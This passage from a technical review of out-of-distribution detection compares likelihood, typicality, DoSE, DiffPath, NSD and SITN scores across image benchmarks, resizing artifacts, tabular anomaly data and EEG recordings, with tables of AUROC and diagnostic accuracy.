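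Success on SVHN doesn't predict success on CIFAR-100 because the two tasks require different information. Typicality and DoSE detect SVHN's house numbers by unusual values of the likelihood or its terms, which depend mostly on an image's texture and simplicity. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are nearly the same in both respects, so telling them apart requires a score that depends on the objects in the images.

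DiffPath shows that a detector can succeed on SVHN with little information about the familiar data. It follows an image along a diffusion model's path to noise, usually in ten steps, and the model predicts the noise in the image at each step. DiffPath sums the first, second and third powers of these predictions, and of their rates of change, to get six totals. It fits a density to the totals of familiar images and flags any image whose totals have low density.

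The diffusion model can be trained on a different dataset from the in-distribution data. Heng and colleagues compared diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA and ImageNet, always fitting the final density to CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The AUROC ranged from 0.742 to 0.939 on SVHN, but only from 0.579 to 0.604 on CIFAR-100. Even training the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 barely improved detection of CIFAR-100.

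Class labels help much more. With them, the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.898 on near-OOD data in the tests by Järve and colleagues.

### Mirrored and upside-down photographs

Morningstar and colleagues also used mirrored CIFAR-10 test images as OOD data. DoSE scored 0.507 with kernel estimates and 0.502 with the SVM, and the other methods scored between 0.499 and 0.501.

The low scores on mirrored images are not really failures. If a source produces every picture as often as its mirror image, mirrored pictures have the same distribution as the originals, and every detector has an AUROC of 0.5. Photographs of cars come close to this, since a car is about as likely to face left as right. Lettering on trucks and ships breaks the symmetry, but only in a small share of the images.

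A person would notice an upside-down truck at once, so DoSE's scores of 0.533 and 0.523 on upside-down photographs are real misses. Mirrored handwritten digits are also detectable in principle, because a mirrored 2 or 7 is a new shape. A VAE's plain likelihood scored 0.839 on them, and DoSE with kernel estimates scored 0.760.

DoSE detected mirrored faces almost perfectly, which earns a high benchmark score, but it would also raise many unwanted alarms if mirrored photographs appeared in practice.

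Whether a mirrored image should count as OOD depends on what the system is used for. Mirroring doesn't matter for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but in a chest X-ray it puts the heart on the wrong side. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, a change in what the data show, from covariate shift, a change in how they look or were recorded. Bomatter and Gouk note that an influential survey limits OOD detection to semantic shift. They argue instead that a detector should protect against model failure, whatever kind of shift causes it.

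Researchers can adapt a score to detect a change they have thought of, such as turning images into photographic negatives. An early version of DiffPath used one total that ignored plus and minus signs, and its AUROC on negatives of CIFAR-10 images was 0.500. The six-total version, which keeps the signs, reached 0.994. With the ImageNet model, however, switching to six totals lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.965 to 0.856.

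### Traces of image preparation

A detector can also score well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its intended use. Tuning on other OOD data can raise the score, as with the mutation rate of the corrupted-background method. So can resizing, which is needed because image datasets differ in resolution and a density model accepts only one.

DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA almost perfectly because it detected a difference in blur caused by resizing. The ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so direct resizing enlarges CIFAR-10 images but shrinks CelebA faces. To make both sets equally blurry, Heng and colleagues first shrank the larger images to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets to 64 by 64. The table compares the AUROCs.

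| Familiar / OOD data | Direct resizing | Matched resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 / Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |

The last row doesn't change because both collections start at 32 by 32 pixels.

With matched resizing, a diffusion model trained on CelebA raised the AUROC on that pair from 0.502 to 0.897. But CelebA is the OOD set there, so the diffusion model had trained on the kind of image the detector was supposed to flag. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.484 on the same pair. The CelebA model's average over all 12 pairs, 0.931, therefore overstates what a user without such images could expect.

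The problem also affects methods other than diffusion models. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) warns that resizing artifacts often make OOD results too optimistic, and that the small size of CIFAR images makes this worse. Simple resizing methods, such as copying the nearest pixel, leave more artifacts than careful interpolation, so the choice of resizing software also matters.

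*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested how much information resizing traces contain by shrinking each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarging it back to its original size, and keeping only the difference between the result and the original. Classifiers trained to name an image's source collection were more accurate with these differences than with the images themselves. ConvNeXt V2's accuracy rose from 84.21 to 88.46 percent, and two other networks also improved.

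The study attributes this to resizing. But the difference images also contain fine detail that shrinking removed, such as camera noise and traces of compression, so resizing may not be the only cause. Either way, the networks could identify a collection without most of the content of its pictures.

### Changed quality, unchanged content

A user may want to detect blur and noise, which can be signs of a faulty camera, even though they are a nuisance in a benchmark about content. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on damaged versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, with five levels of severity for each kind of damage.

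CovariateFlow is a flow designed to detect sensor faults. A blurring filter splits the image into a coarse part $x_L$ and the remaining fine detail $x_H$, and the flow learns the density $p(x_H \mid x_L)$. This assumes that a sensor fault changes the fine detail that normally accompanies a given coarse part, even if the content stays the same. The assumption doesn't fit every kind of damage in the test, because lower contrast also changes the coarse part.

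They found that the plain likelihood catches noise but rates blurred and recolored images as highly probable. The length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, which they call typicality, had the opposite strengths. Their Normalized Score Distance (NSD) combines the two:

$$\mathrm{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

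The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from the training images. The first term is essentially the single-image typicality test from the earlier section, and the second applies the same two-sided test to the gradient length. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all kinds and levels of damage.

| Model and training set | Likelihood | Gradient length | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
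| CovariateFlow, CIFAR-10 | 0.583 | 0.455 | 0.749 |
| Glow, ImageNet-200 | 0.362 | 0.510 | 0.645 |
| CovariateFlow, ImageNet-200 | 0.255 | 0.618 | 0.723 |

NSD is best in every row, and its results improve with severity. For CovariateFlow on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.659 at the mildest level to 0.817 at the strongest. However, Viviers and colleagues compared filter widths by their AUROC on damaged ImageNet-200 images, so tuning on OOD data may also have improved these results.

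The averages depend on which kinds of damage a benchmark includes. The likelihood does worse on ImageNet-200 partly because that test has fewer kinds of noise. In Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching results for 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10, excluding the four kinds of noise lowers the likelihood's average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.48, typicality's from 0.69 to 0.61, and DoSE's from 0.78 to 0.72. The average for Signal in the Noise (SITN) falls only from 0.85 to 0.83.

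### Data in tables

Most data in business and medicine are tables, with one row per customer or patient and a column for each feature. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* examined whether likelihoods fail there as they do on images. A low AUROC alone can't answer this, because some anomalies are hard for every method. The study therefore compares the likelihood with $k$ other detectors. With $A_0$ for the likelihood's AUROC and $A_i$ for that of detector $i$, the behavior counts as counterintuitive if

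$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma$$

Most other detectors must do better, each by a substantial margin. The study set $\beta$ between 8/13 and 12/13 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.6.

It compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. No data set met the definition. The flow's likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the best competitor. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast data set, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 0.5 there.

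The second condition is strict, since one competitor with a tiny lead is enough to rule out a counterintuitive case. On yeast, the smallest lead was 0.0002. But using the largest lead instead of the smallest would not have produced a case either, because no competitor led by more than 0.166 on any tabular data set.

The first of the study's two explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench data sets have under 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. When unfamiliar data have sufficiently low entropy, each additional independent feature can increase their log-likelihood advantage over familiar data. In the earlier Gaussian example, if familiar features have variance 1 and unfamiliar ones have variance 0.25, the AUROC of the likelihood falls from about 0.30 with one feature to 0.10 with four and 0.02 with ten.

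The same example suggests that low dimension can't be the whole explanation, because ten features are enough to reverse the ranking almost completely. Tabular anomalies must also be less likely to form such narrow clusters inside the normal data. An experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. It compressed images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a flow on these. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, so the ranking was still reversed. With the two data sets swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862.

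The second explanation is that features in tables are less strongly correlated than neighboring pixels. The study measures this by dividing the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary, by the number of features. This ratio was at most 0.02 for four image collections, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular data sets. Among the 28 tabular data sets on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82 percent had a ratio below 0.5. That share means little without the corresponding share for the other 19 data sets.

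Likelihoods detected anomalies poorly in five of the 47 tabular data sets, with AUROCs below 0.6. The study treats tables with very many features or strong correlations, such as genomic data, as exceptions to its account.

### Brain recordings and diagnostic accuracy

Bomatter and Gouk tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They measured how well the detectors recognize altered recordings and whether the detectors prevent wrong diagnoses.

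One of the two clinical data sets, TUAB, has recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labeled normal or abnormal. The other, CAUEEG, covers 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. On each data set, a flow-matching model was trained without labels and a classifier with them, both on two-second segments from 19 channels.

They then altered test recordings in five ways that can occur in practice: using the wrong sampling rate, shuffling channels, changing the reference electrode, filtering out slow activity, and filtering out fast activity. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB for the strongest version of each alteration, except for the reference change, where it uses the bipolar scheme. The class-probability score flags segments where the classifier's highest class probability is low.

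| Distortion | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN | Class probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.383 | 0.654 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.526 | 0.775 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Slow activity removed | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.446 | 0.285 |
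| Fast activity removed | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.511 | 0.541 |

The likelihood fails here for the same reason as on images. Doubling the sampling rate or removing fast activity makes a recording smoother, and smoother recordings get higher likelihoods. Completely flat segments got the highest. Typicality and DoSE correct this when the distortion is strong, but for the mildest filters on TUAB both were within 0.01 of guessing, while SITN scored 0.604 and 0.822.

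DoSE's advantage over typicality depended on the data set. It was small on TUAB, as it was for flow-matching models on images. On CAUEEG with a moderate filter on fast activity, DoSE scored 0.943 and typicality scored 0.700. DoSE also slightly outperformed SITN on a few CAUEEG distortions.

Three other scores based on the classifier's outputs also performed close to chance on most distortions. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that such scores do better on popular image benchmarks because those benchmarks mostly test new classes of object and often allow detectors to train on extra OOD data.

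To measure the effect on diagnosis, they mixed TUAB test segments with copies at double the sampling rate. The classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5 percent on the originals to 67.5 percent on the mixture, which implies about 54.5 percent on the altered copies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then tested three rules for withholding a diagnosis, which applied when SITN flagged a segment, when the classifier was too uncertain, or when either occurred. The table gives the share of segments diagnosed and the accuracy on them.

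| Reason to refuse | Originals answered | Accuracy | Mixture answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Classifier uncertainty | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN let through only about one in 200 altered segments, which restored the original accuracy. The uncertainty rule accepted a slightly larger share of the altered segments than of the originals, so it offered almost no protection against them. But it improved accuracy on the originals, where SITN's score was a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. The combination worked best because the two methods address different errors.

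This was a favorable test for SITN, which had an AUROC of 0.989 for this distortion. Milder distortions would be harder to screen out. A detectable change is also not always harmful. On CAUEEG, SITN and DoSE detected the removal of fast activity almost perfectly, although it affected the diagnosis less than other distortions did.

Differences between people make it harder still to say what a detector should flag. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's recordings to distinguish imagined left-hand movements from right-hand ones. SITN clearly separated this person's recordings from those of the eight others. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably for six of them, so flagging their recordings was useful, but it was higher for the other two than for the person the classifier was trained on.
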